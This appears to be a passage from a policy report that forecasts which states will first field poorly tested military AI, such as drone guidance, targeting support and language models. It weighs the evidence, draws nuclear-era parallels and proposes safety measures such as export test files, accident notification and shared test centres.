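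As a rough test, suppose access became equal, with every state now below 0.8 rising to that level. Sudan would then score 0.65 and rank first, ahead of Russia at 0.58, while Indonesia would rise only to 0.06 and stay last. Poverty predicts fairly well which states will skip the tests, but whether a state uses the weapon at all depends on whether it is at war. On these numbers, the claim would become right about poor states at war but remain wrong about poor states at peace.

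Comparing states in similar circumstances gives the same answer so far. Among states at peace, Indonesia would probably know less than richer Singapore about a drone it bought, but it has shown no sign of buying sooner. Among states at war, the richer ones fielded less reliable AI first. There are only a few such cases, and they are explained by a gap in access that is closing. If guidance modules keep spreading, importers in civil wars could overtake the larger armies by about 2029, at least in the share of their strikes that depend on untested software.

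### Drone guidance, decision support and language models

A state's access and pressure vary by kind of software, so a single ranking hides important differences. The probabilities below are also judgments. An event counts only if UN investigators, the government concerned, or an independent examination of wreckage or records establishes it.

| Software | Event | Likeliest to be first | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 |
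|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone guidance | A state other than Russia uses drones that choose and attack ground targets without human approval | Ukraine | 65% | 85% |
| Drone guidance | An importer in a civil war does so | Sudan | 20% | 50% |
| Drone guidance | A poor state at peace does so | No clear candidate | 3% | 10% |
| Drone guidance | An army flies thousands of small drones with a general-purpose model on board | Ukraine, Russia or China | 15% | 50% |
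| Decision support | An investigation partly blames reliance on targeting software for a strike after Minab that killed ten or more civilians | United States or Israel | 30% | 65% |
| Language models | An investigation finds that a model's error contributed to someone's death in an operation | United States | 15% | 45% |

Kempkey and colleagues express their own judgments on a scale from British intelligence, on which "likely" means roughly 55% to 75% and "highly unlikely" means 10% to 20%.

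Ukraine's figure is 65% because it is already testing drones that make the final choice. A ceasefire that lasted through 2027 would reduce the figure to perhaps 40%. The figure for importers multiplies two estimates. The chance that an importer uses such a drone by the end of 2027 is perhaps 40%, and the chance that anyone establishes in time that this happened is about half, which gives 20%. For the end of 2029, both estimates are nearer 70%, which gives about 50%.

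The forecast in the row on general-purpose models depends on hardware. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, estimates that at least one to three years will pass before a model as capable as today's best can fit on most drones. The model would also have to respond quickly enough to guide a drone diving at a truck. GovAI expects armies to field weaker autonomous systems in the meantime, especially where the stakes are lower, as in places without civilians. The attack on Kyiv shows that an army that puts little value on enemy civilians will use such systems around them too.

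Decision support favours rich or well-supported states because it needs sensors, secure links and years of surveillance. If only access changes, to 1.0 for Israel, 0.7 for Ukraine, 0.5 for Russia and 0.1 for Sudan, Israel comes first with 0.48, followed by Ukraine with 0.42 and Russia with 0.36. The United States stays at 0.25 and Sudan falls to 0.08. Ukraine is often seen as a drone power, but it also uses decision support. Kempkey and colleagues cite a Ukrainian official who said in 2024 that its Avengers software was finding 12,000 targets a week in drone footage. Having a person check each target for one minute would take 200 hours a week, which a few analysts could do if their commanders let them.

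The probability for decision support is lower than one would expect from the number of strikes, because investigations are slow. The Pentagon was still withholding its findings on Minab nine months after the strike. To count for 2027, a new strike would have to happen, be investigated and have its findings made public within thirteen months.

The pressure to field language models comes more from orders, such as the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, than from battle. Raising the American *P* to 0.8 and lowering its *S* to 0.4 for this software gives 0.48. Staff work rarely decides whether a town falls, so *P* is 0.4 for Israel, Ukraine and Russia, which all come to about 0.2. The United States is therefore likely to be the first to field unreliable language models, though probably not unreliable drones.

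Maven relied mainly on computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, and has only recently added large language models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Investigators who find an error "in Maven" would therefore need to establish whether a language model or the older software produced it before assigning blame. A chatbot's error has nearly led American forces to board a ship, so a fatal chatbot error by 2029 is plausible. But investigators may find it hard to show that one wrong summary changed a decision.

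### Signs that would confirm or overturn the forecast

A ceasefire in Ukraine would be the most useful test of whether pressure explains hasty approvals. Ukraine cut its approval times after the invasion, so if pressure was the cause, its ministry should lengthen trials again within a year or two of the fighting's end. If approvals still took two weeks and drones that choose their own targets kept reaching units, pressure would be a weaker explanation, and habit or commercial interest would be a stronger one. *P* should then have less weight in the ranking.

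If the wreckage of a drone that hit a target in Sudan without a working radio link contained a recognition computer, that would raise Sudan's access score to at least 0.6 and put it near the top. Similar wreckage in several poor countries within a short time would be the best evidence yet for the poverty claim. Zaidan and Parcover discuss how drone skills from Sudan's war could spread across the Sahel to groups such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State.

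Supply could also tighten. Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026) reports that new rules take effect on 18 November 2026. Higher prices or long delays for Chinese autopilots would show that the rules work, and would lower the scores of importers first. China also supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russia's drones, but Russian buyers have often got round export controls. If drones in Sudan keep flying with Chinese autopilots through 2027, the rules should not change the forecast.

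For the United States, a record of what the Barrier Removal Board waives would be more informative than any strategy document. If the Pentagon rebuilt its test office and published error rates for targeting software, *S* could rise to 0.7, and the American score would fall to 0.15. International declarations are weaker evidence. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign the declaration at the next summit, in Spain. The American change of position is consistent with the pressure to hurry, but China's refusal reveals little about what its units use.

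Two findings would seriously undermine the whole approach. The first is that a poor state at peace fielded self-targeting drones before any importer at war did, which is very unlikely under the forecast. The second is that error rates, measured the same way across armies, were no higher for armies that test little than for those that test a lot. The formula assumes that skipping tests makes systems less reliable, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

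### Traps in reading the evidence

The number of publicly known failures depends on how often an army uses a system, how often the system fails, and how often those failures become public. Suppose one army makes 10,000 strikes with a 2% error rate, and observers document a tenth of its errors, or 20. Another army makes 500 strikes with a 10% error rate, but observers document only one in fifty of its errors, or one. The first army appears to make twenty times as many errors, although its error rate is a fifth of the second's. Ukraine and Russia resemble the first army, because drones carry out most of their strikes and cameras cover the battlefield. A border force in a closed country would resemble the second.

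Death counts cause similar confusion. The UN Human Rights Office counted over 1,630 civilian deaths from drones in Sudan in the first ten months of 2026 (Bernacchi, 2026, *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan*). But the total includes deliberate attacks on civilians as well as mistakes, and drones flown by people as well as any that flew themselves. Without the number of strikes and their intended targets, nobody can calculate a software failure rate from it.

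Even a well-documented failure may be misclassified. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on the way, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), which is a navigation fault rather than proof that recognition software mistook people for a target. Some experts argue that autonomous weapons are safer than the alternatives, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), while the Red Cross strongly opposes using them without human control. Settling that dispute would require error rates for piloted drones under the same jamming, but armies publish as little about those as about their software.

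Secrecy distorts estimates most for states at peace. China's score is based partly on the lack of any public failure, which is weak evidence about an army at peace. If China had already fielded such systems widely and its real *P* were 0.6 instead of 0.3, its score would be 0.27 and it would rank just above the United States.

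## What unreliable military AI means for other countries

The states that field unreliable AI first may do other countries less harm than states with more reliable systems, because harm depends on how often an army uses a system as well as how often the system fails. Suppose the United States got 1% of its 13,000 strikes in Iran wrong and a smaller army got 10% of 200 strikes wrong. The United States would make 130 errors and the smaller army 20. If all errors were equally serious, the United States would do 6.5 times as much harm, even though each of the smaller army's strikes was ten times as likely to go wrong.

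Where and when errors happen can matter far more than a 6.5-fold difference in their number. Suppose one error in 10,000 starts a clash with another state when the fighting is far from that state's forces, but one in 100 does so beside its nuclear missiles during a crisis. If the larger army makes all its 130 errors far from the other state's forces, the chance that at least one starts a clash is about 1.3%. If the smaller army makes all its 20 errors near the missiles during a crisis, the chance is about 18%. Nobody has measured such rates, so the example shows only how a small user can be the greater danger.

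### Strikes on the wrong people or the wrong side

The American strike on Minab and the Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia both killed another country's civilians. Allies are also at risk. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado with two crew. British pilots depended on a system operated by American soldiers, who had false confidence in its ability to tell friend from foe. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites the Patriot cases as examples of automation bias, which means trusting a machine more than its accuracy justifies.

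Armed forces accept a good deal of risk even to their own people, and foreign civilians have even less protection from shortcuts in testing. Scharre (2021) writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that accidents outside war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020. The programme for the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, was under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

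### A missile in the wrong country

No machine error is known to have started a war, but there have been dangerous false alarms. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, concluded that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction to his superiors. Oko did not use machine learning, so the case illustrates the risk of acting on a machine's warning but not the particular faults of learned software.

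On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports that the missile landed about 125 kilometres inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody. The Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, attributes the calm on both sides to the absence of casualties. If the missile had hit a crowded building, the accident could have caused a much more serious crisis.

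India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, according to TRT World, and five months later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Explaining an error by machine-learning software could take even longer, since engineers may not be able to say why a model chose a target. Horowitz notes that it is hard to convince a rival that a software error was an accident. The rival may have only minutes or hours to decide whether to believe the explanation.

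Two automated systems could also provoke each other. Scharre compares this to stock-market "flash crashes", in which prices swing violently while trading programs react to one another within milliseconds. Regulators can pause trading, but no authority can stop two states' drones. No such clash between armies is publicly known, so the comparison shows only how one could happen, not how likely it is.

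### Stolen and resold software

*The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (Sagan, 2001) recounts that the United States refused to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons until after the September 2001 attacks, when it worried that al-Qaeda members or Taliban supporters might steal a weapon or nuclear material from a storage site. The owner of stolen recognition software may never find out about the theft, because a thief can copy the software and leave the original in place, whereas a warhead is hard to steal and its owner would notice that it was missing.

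Hacking tools are a closer precedent. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within about a month, the WannaCry attack had used one of them and disabled computers in many countries, including some in British hospitals. Resale already supplies hardware for military AI, such as the Nvidia modules in Russian drones.

A stolen model, like an imported one, may fail in new terrain, and its user cannot ask the developer for updates. If it recognises nothing, it does little harm, but it is more dangerous if it mistakes many other objects for targets.

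### An arms race or a race to cut testing

Rivals can also harm each other by rushing to keep up with each other. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, argued in 2021 that military competition in AI was not an arms race. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two comparable rivals push each other to increase military spending by more than 10% a year, instead of the usual 4% to 5%. The United States spent about $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, or 0.7% of its defence budget.

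That figure is now six years old, but Scharre's main concern does not depend on it. He warned of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armed forces cut tests because they fear a rival will field a system first. Two states can race in this way without spending more, since skipping a trial saves money. The race models describe the same danger.

Scharre cites poison gas in the First World War as a precedent. Germany's interest in chemical weapons came partly from fear of French work on them, and gas then increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage. The case shows how fear can spread a weapon, but it offers little evidence about testing. Even a slow bureaucracy can rush testing, the step that matters most for safety. Scharre's example is the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight, although the programme took 25 years to reach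 its first operational deployment.

Official statements can add to the pressure to shorten testing. In 2021 a US national commission predicted that Russia and China would probably field AI tested less rigorously than American systems. Scharre advised governments not to speak of an "AI arms race", because such claims could encourage other states to take shortcuts. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy gives Chinese planners a reason to shorten their own trials, although there is no public evidence that they have.

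### Are new nuclear powers less safe?

The long debate about nuclear weapons is the closest parallel to the question of whether newcomers handle dangerous technology worse than established powers. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that new nuclear states would look after their weapons because an accidental strike on another country could bring retaliation. He also argued that a country able to build the bomb would have skilled scientists and engineers, and that a small arsenal would be easier to control than thousands of warheads. The first nuclear powers, in his account, had controlled crude early weapons even when relations between them were at their worst. He suspected that some Western fears about new nuclear states rested on prejudice.

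Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that a state can want to be safe and still fail to be. In *More Will Be Worse*, he argues that the organizations that run nuclear weapons follow fixed routines, compete with one another and often blame junior staff for accidents, giving them a reason to hide mistakes. He expects these problems to be worse in new nuclear states. Poor ones may lack the money and skill to design safe weapons. UN inspectors found that Iraq's planned bomb was so unstable that one feared it could go off if it fell off a desk. Secret programmes also get less outside scrutiny and may be unable to run full tests.

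Many new nuclear states border their enemies, so they have little time to check a warning. Their leaders may also fear that a first strike will kill them before they can order retaliation, and so give junior commanders permission to launch. Saddam Hussein did this with chemical and biological weapons in the Gulf War. His officers were to fire at Israel if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. In January 1991 American bombs set off such a large explosion in an Iraqi ammunition bunker that Soviet and Israeli officials contacted Washington about it. An Iraqi officer with permission to launch could have mistaken a similar explosion nearer Baghdad for a nuclear attack.

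Most of the best-documented close calls come from the United States. Several happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962:

- At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the air force put nuclear warheads on nine of ten test missiles, then launched the tenth on a test it had scheduled earlier. Nobody considered that Soviet observers might mistake the test for an attack.
- At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers altered their missiles so that they could launch them without outside authority. Someone later changed the evidence to hide this from senior commanders.
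- Radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A technician had loaded a training tape into the live system.

The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling over its radar station at Thule, Greenland, to check whether a loss of contact with the station meant a Soviet attack. This safety measure created another danger, because the bomber carried nuclear weapons and a crash that set one off would have looked like a Soviet attack.

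These cases support Sagan's view of organizations, but none led to war, and he accepts that new nuclear states had suffered no catastrophic accident. He treats the United States as a hard test for his theory because it had a professional military under firm civilian control. He reasons that if such mistakes happened there, they should be worse elsewhere. That is plausible, but counts of known accidents cannot prove it, because the United States had far more weapons than new nuclear states and has released more records about them.

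A record without accidents is also weak evidence of safety. India and Pakistan have each gone 28 years since their 1998 tests without a known accidental nuclear explosion, a total of 56 country-years. By the rule of three, this record excludes only accident rates above about 5% per country per year. If the true rate were 2%, there would still be about a one in three chance that neither country had an accident in that time.

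Waltz's argument about incentives is weaker for small drones. A drone that hits the wrong van rarely provokes retaliation against its owner, so the owner has less reason to be careful. Waltz also thought it fortunate that nuclear weapons spread slowly, and Arms Control Wonk (2009) lists among his claims that they were unlikely to spread faster than new owners could adjust. Guidance modules have spread much faster, and updates keep changing them. Sagan's points about secrecy and unreported mistakes therefore apply to drones better than Waltz's optimism does, but Waltz's argument is strongest where AI comes close to nuclear weapons.

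### Why weak nuclear powers may take more risks

Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, say that strategic stability exists when rivals deter each other and neither has a rational reason to escalate to nuclear use. This stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz argues that states confident in this ability have little need for risky AI in their nuclear forces. A state that fears losing its leaders or missiles in the first hours of a war may be tempted to automate, launch as soon as it receives a warning, or let junior commanders launch. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation than other nuclear powers.

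Sagan argued in 2001 that the structure of an arsenal affects the risk of accidents more than its size does. India and Pakistan have fewer weapons than the superpowers had, but they are so close that missiles would take very little time to arrive. Just before Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998, its intelligence officers told the prime minister that India and Israel were about to attack the test site. The warning was false, and it is still unclear whether the officers believed it or invented it to push him into testing.

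Horowitz expects people's trust in a technology to pass through three stages. At first they trust it too much. After disappointments and accidents they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With enough experience, their trust comes to match its performance. He thinks the danger to strategic stability is greatest in the first stage, and countries that field systems early are the most likely to be in it.

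Overconfidence is especially dangerous with rare events. Suppose warning software detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, only about 1% of alarms are real. If the chance rises to one in 100 during a crisis, about 91% of alarms are real, so officers have good reason to believe an alarm, even though a false one is just as likely as before. An officer who overestimates the danger of the crisis or the accuracy of the software will be even less likely to doubt a false alarm.

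Ordinary military AI can affect nuclear forces too, for example if drones track a rival's mobile missile launchers. If software finds each of 20 launchers 95% of the time, independently, it has a 36% chance of finding them all. A commander who thinks it works 99% of the time would put that chance at 82% and might believe that a first strike could succeed. The rival may also overestimate the software and fear such a strike. Horowitz doubts that tracking would be enough, because the launchers would move while the attacker's missiles were on the way.

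He also thinks people often exaggerate the risk of escalation, because leaders like to keep control, armed forces want systems that work, and faster warnings could give a president more time to think. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a 2026 interview in Texas National Security Review, he says systems that do not work will not reach the field. That may be true of nuclear warning systems, but armies have already fielded drones and target lists without knowing how often they fail.

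Horowitz raises two objections to his own view. First, many small AI components, each fairly reliable, might interact in ways that nobody can predict, much as Sagan warned about complex organizations. Second, Russia and China have worried for decades that an American strike could destroy their leadership, so the weakest nuclear powers may not be the only ones tempted to take risks.

For now, AI seems to have a limited role in nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They also note that China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons.

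### Which harms cross borders

Most errors in a civil war harm local people, as would happen if a drone in Sudan mistook a market for a military camp. Other countries are affected more directly when the victims are foreign, as with the aid workers Israel killed in Gaza or the German embassy that Russian drones damaged in Kyiv, but neither case led to fighting with the governments affected. Stolen software and the practice of rushing tests can also spread to other countries without any misdirected strike.

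The forecast of which states will field unreliable AI first is a poor guide to which states their neighbours should fear most. Pakistan and North Korea are not among the eight examples, and in peacetime both would probably score low on pressure to field drones. But one false alarm in either country's nuclear warning system could do more harm to people in India or South Korea than thousands of drone errors could do in Sudan.

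## Measures that could make early systems safer

Most proposals for making military AI safer suit states at peace, which have the least reason to hurry. The forecast's scores can be used to compare where outside help would do the most good. If outsiders raised the testing capacity a state actually uses, *S*, by 0.2, its score would fall by 0.2 × *A* × *P*, which is 0.16 for Ukraine, 0.14 for Russia, 0.07 for Sudan and less than 0.01 for Indonesia. The scores are too rough for the exact figures to matter, but help clearly does more for an army that is fighting and can easily get the software. Of Ukraine and Russia, only Ukraine is likely to accept help from the countries most able to give it.

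Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed strikes and gain nothing by reporting that a drone hit the wrong vehicle. Donors could pay for a replacement drone whenever a unit documents such an error. At $480 a drone, 1,000 reports would cost $480,000. American aviation uses a similar incentive. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional ones. Ukraine might still refuse, because leaked reports would help Russian propaganda and could lead to prosecutions. The scheme would also have to exclude deliberate attacks on civilians.

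### Sharing safety methods with a rival

The closest precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear warhead without a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American warheads in Europe, many of which were near allied troops. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of it.

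In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared this kind of technology, comparing its dealings with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, China in the 1990s, and Pakistan and Russia in the 2000s. He argues that political will is enough to share simple technologies, because a rival can build its own version once it knows the idea. Sharing complex ones requires engineers from both sides to work together, which may reveal how the weapons themselves work, so the engineers must first build trust.

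Goodwill is not always enough for countries to share safety technology, as relations between the United States and China show. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn, while the United States led in all of them and was eager to resume work that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. But the United States did not give China its nuclear weapon locks, and cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories collapsed in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese espionage.

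Methods for testing military AI are easy to share. A government can publish how to choose decoys, count wrong-target errors or check a model's confidence scores without handing over a model, and writing the guide takes little more than staff time. Techniques that make recognition more robust are harder to share. Adding a lock to a warhead does not make it more powerful, but software that mistakes fewer buses for tanks will probably also hit more tanks. A leading power therefore has good reason to share its test methods and keep its robustness techniques to itself.

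Published testing methods would help Turkey's exporters, and importing countries with a few engineers, more than they would help Russia. Russian developers probably know how to run a trial, but their commanders don't require one before launching drones over Ukrainian cities.

The main objection is that safer systems encourage riskier use, as the race models predict in some conditions. The nuclear locks give this some support. Congress had worried about who controlled the warheads in Europe, and the locks made it easier to keep them there. The number of warheads had grown to about 7,000 by the end of the 1960s, though partly for other reasons, including NATO's fear of Soviet tanks. For AI, the objection is strongest for a state such as China, which may be holding back partly because its commanders distrust the software. It is weak for Russia and Ukraine, which already fly drones with such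 software every day.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a bargain between two competitors in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not divert it to weapons.

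A leader cannot always credibly promise to keep paying a laggard to stop competing, because the laggard may fall so far behind that the leader no longer has a reason to pay. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement, and that threat gives the leader a reason to honor it.

When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is moderate. If the gap is large, the laggard probably poses too little threat for the leader to offer it a deal. If the gap is small, the laggard probably has too good a chance of winning, and too little left to learn, to accept one.

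The bargain doesn't need perfect monitoring, and a sum much simpler than their model shows why. Suppose the shared knowledge is worth *k* a year to the laggard and secret racing would add *g* a year until the leader found out. The leader discovers cheating with probability *q* each year and then stops sharing for good. The laggard values next year at a fraction *δ* of this year. Keeping the agreement is worth *k*/(1 − *δ*) in total, and cheating is worth (*k* + *g*)/(1 − *δ*(1 − *q*)). The laggard therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

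*k*/*g* ≥ (1 − *δ*)/(*δq*)

If the leader detects cheating half the time and the laggard values next year at 90% of this year, the shared knowledge needs to be worth only 22% of what cheating would bring to deter it. A government that may lose the war before next year cares much less about the future. If it values next year at half of this year, the knowledge must be worth twice as much as cheating.

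Russia and Ukraine are therefore very unlikely to strike such a bargain while they are fighting. China and the United States are at peace, but the gap between them may be too small, since open Chinese models are only about three months behind on general benchmarks. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because a drone that picks its own target looks the same from outside as one controlled by a pilot. The leader would also have to give up part of its lead, and Washington refused China much smaller concessions in the 1990s.

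### Conditions on exports

Sellers could supply each weapon with a test file, training on the weapon's limits and a promise to investigate reported errors. The test file would list the software version, the conditions of each trial, the number of trials and the number of wrong-target errors. Sellers are better placed than buyers to pay for the tests because they can spread the cost over every unit they sell. The four-condition test of a cheap guided drone in the earlier example used about $960,000 worth of drones. That would add 12% to an average price of $800 if the seller spread it over 10,000 drones, and 1.2% over 100,000.

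On 4 September 2026 the delegate of Turkey, one of the main sellers, told a Geneva meeting that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A test file contains none of these. Buyers may still want some training images, because the file cannot show whether the software was trained on images of their terrain. A list of the places and seasons the images cover would give buyers much of that information without releasing the images.

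Goussac and Boulanin found that states are working out separately how to buy military AI responsibly, without shared lessons or a common vocabulary. If several governments agreed on one format for test files, buyers could require it in their contracts and compare rival products.

If exporters attach safety conditions to sales, a buyer at war may refuse to wait for the required paperwork and go elsewhere, as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did when Washington would not sell them armed drones. The conditions therefore need the agreement of several exporters, including China and Turkey, which both sold drones to those countries. Iran, which also exports drones, has little reason to join. The conditions also don't cover a buyer that adds a cheap guidance module to a piloted drone.

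If a seller stops deliveries when a buyer reports civilian deaths, the buyer will not report again. But if the seller always keeps delivering, it may be arming a government that attacks civilians on purpose. Under a workable rule, the seller would fix the software when the buyer reports an error, and suspend deliveries only for deliberate attacks and unreported errors. In Sudan, a seller would struggle to tell deliberate attacks from errors without investigators on the ground.

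### What the agreements require on testing

None of the international documents on military AI or autonomous weapons creates a new duty to measure a system's failure rate before fielding it.

| Document | What it covers that bears on testing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration led by the United States, 2023 | Rigorous testing within defined uses and throughout a system's life, with monitoring of systems that keep learning | Voluntary |
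| A Coruña summit declaration, February 2026 | Risk assessments and training | Voluntary |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | No test standard; they mainly call for more talks | Not binding |
| UN experts' report on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | Users must be able to understand a system's effects in different circumstances | Basis for further talks |

The Political Declaration has the clearest wording on testing. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The United States wrote it, but a voluntary promise to other countries is unlikely to restrain the Pentagon, because the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's own testing rules.

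In February 2026, 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) describes a 20-point declaration that includes human oversight of weapons and clear chains of command. Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only about a third of the countries present endorsed it at the summit. The official list of endorsers in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45. It includes Pakistan and Singapore, as well as Ukraine and Turkey, but none of the other six states in the ranking.

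More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's document and more than 60 endorsed the second's. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, notes that the third summit's document was the first that neither Washington nor Beijing supported. Waldersee's sources said that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some other countries hesitate. The American and Chinese reasons can only be inferred. The declaration was voluntary, so an objection to binding law cannot fully explain the American refusal. The United States probably did not want to make even a political promise that critics could use against its drive for speed. China had also declined to endorse the second summit's document. It says it supports rules for new weapons made by consensus within the UN's weapons convention, where it can block any text it dislikes.

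In December 2024, 166 states in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. In November 2025, the United States joined Russia in opposing a new one. These votes show what most governments want, but they don't legally bind the states that vote no.

The talks that could produce binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, its group of experts agreed on a report. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the group defined these systems as a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing death, without a human operator's intervention. The group's chair recorded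 that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A Kargu that can attack by itself should therefore count even if its maker advertises it as piloted, and so should a Turkish drone fitted with a Ukrainian module if the two together can choose a target.

EJIL: Talk! warns that the wording may also cover sensors that can contribute to such an attack, so states might have to review equipment that is not a weapon. But the wording probably does not cover target lists that people approve, such as Lavender's. The rules would then not apply to the errors that Israel and the United States made with decision-support systems.

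The experts' wording on testing is weak. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states "should" test systems before deployment, including with realistic simulations. It also bans using a weapon whose effects its user cannot anticipate and limit. Read strictly, this ban could cover any untested system, since nobody can anticipate the effects of software with an unknown failure rate. At a January 2026 meeting, some participants complained that earlier agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was no longer in the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

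Austria said that a few delegations had forced late changes and the removal of important paragraphs, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how humans control its weapons. Turkey accepted that states "must" conduct legal reviews, but only as far as their existing obligations require, and it has not joined the treaty that requires such reviews.

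The convention's parties met again in November to decide what to do with the report. They work by consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this significant progress, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

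The convention's protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years to enter into force after states adopted it in 1995. Even if states adopted a new protocol at the end of 2028, it would take effect in late 2031 on the same schedule, well after the date by which the forecast gives an even chance that an importer in a civil war will have used drones that choose their own targets. It would also bind only the states that joined. An easier step for the 2027 session would be to require states to record the conditions and error rates of their tests, even if they keep the results secret, so that commanders could not say nobody had asked for this information.

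### Telling rivals about accidents

The experts' 2025 draft would have required states to investigate and report possible violations internally, but not to tell anyone else. Rival states have already promised to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 2007, and under an earlier one they announce ballistic missile tests in advance.

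The BrahMos that India fired into Pakistan in March 2022 fell outside both agreements because it was a cruise missile and carried no nuclear warhead. India publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later. An agreement requiring notice of any weapon that crosses the border by mistake would have covered it. Such an agreement would cost almost nothing, since the two armies already have a hotline. The notice would need to give only the time, the type of weapon, its last known course and what the owner is doing to stop a second launch.

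A notice that a strike was accidental is useful only if the rival believes it, and a deliberate attacker could send the same notice. Grounding every drone with the same software for a few days would make the claim more credible, because an attacker would not want to give up the use of those drones. That is a small sacrifice for India or Pakistan in peacetime but a serious one for Russia, which depends on its drones every night. Notifying Ukraine of an error would also tell its engineers which decoys work.

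Russia has a stronger reason to notify neighbours with which it is not at war. In September 2025 about twenty of its drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Russia said it had not planned to strike Polish targets. If the drones had strayed, a prompt notice might have calmed the dispute, although Russia may prefer to leave NATO uncertain.

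### Shared test centres

Small armies that buy the same drone could test it together. Testing it in all 72 combinations of conditions from the earlier example would use up drones worth at least $10.4 million. If ten armies split that equally, each would pay about $1 million, plus its share of the cost of the range and staff. They could instead divide the bill by the size of their orders, and could charge manufacturers that want a certificate. Richer supporters of responsible military AI, such as Japan or the Netherlands, could pay the poorest armies' shares.

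Indonesia has varied terrain but few evaluators, so it would be a good testing partner for Singapore, which has evaluators but so little land that much of its army trains abroad. A defence agreement in force since 2024 already lets Singapore's forces train in parts of Indonesia. But the two countries remain wary of each other, and either could learn how to fool the other's drones from a full set of test results. They could cut costs by sharing the range, decoys and test methods while keeping their scores private, but then neither could add the other's trials to its own to get a tighter bound on the failure rate.

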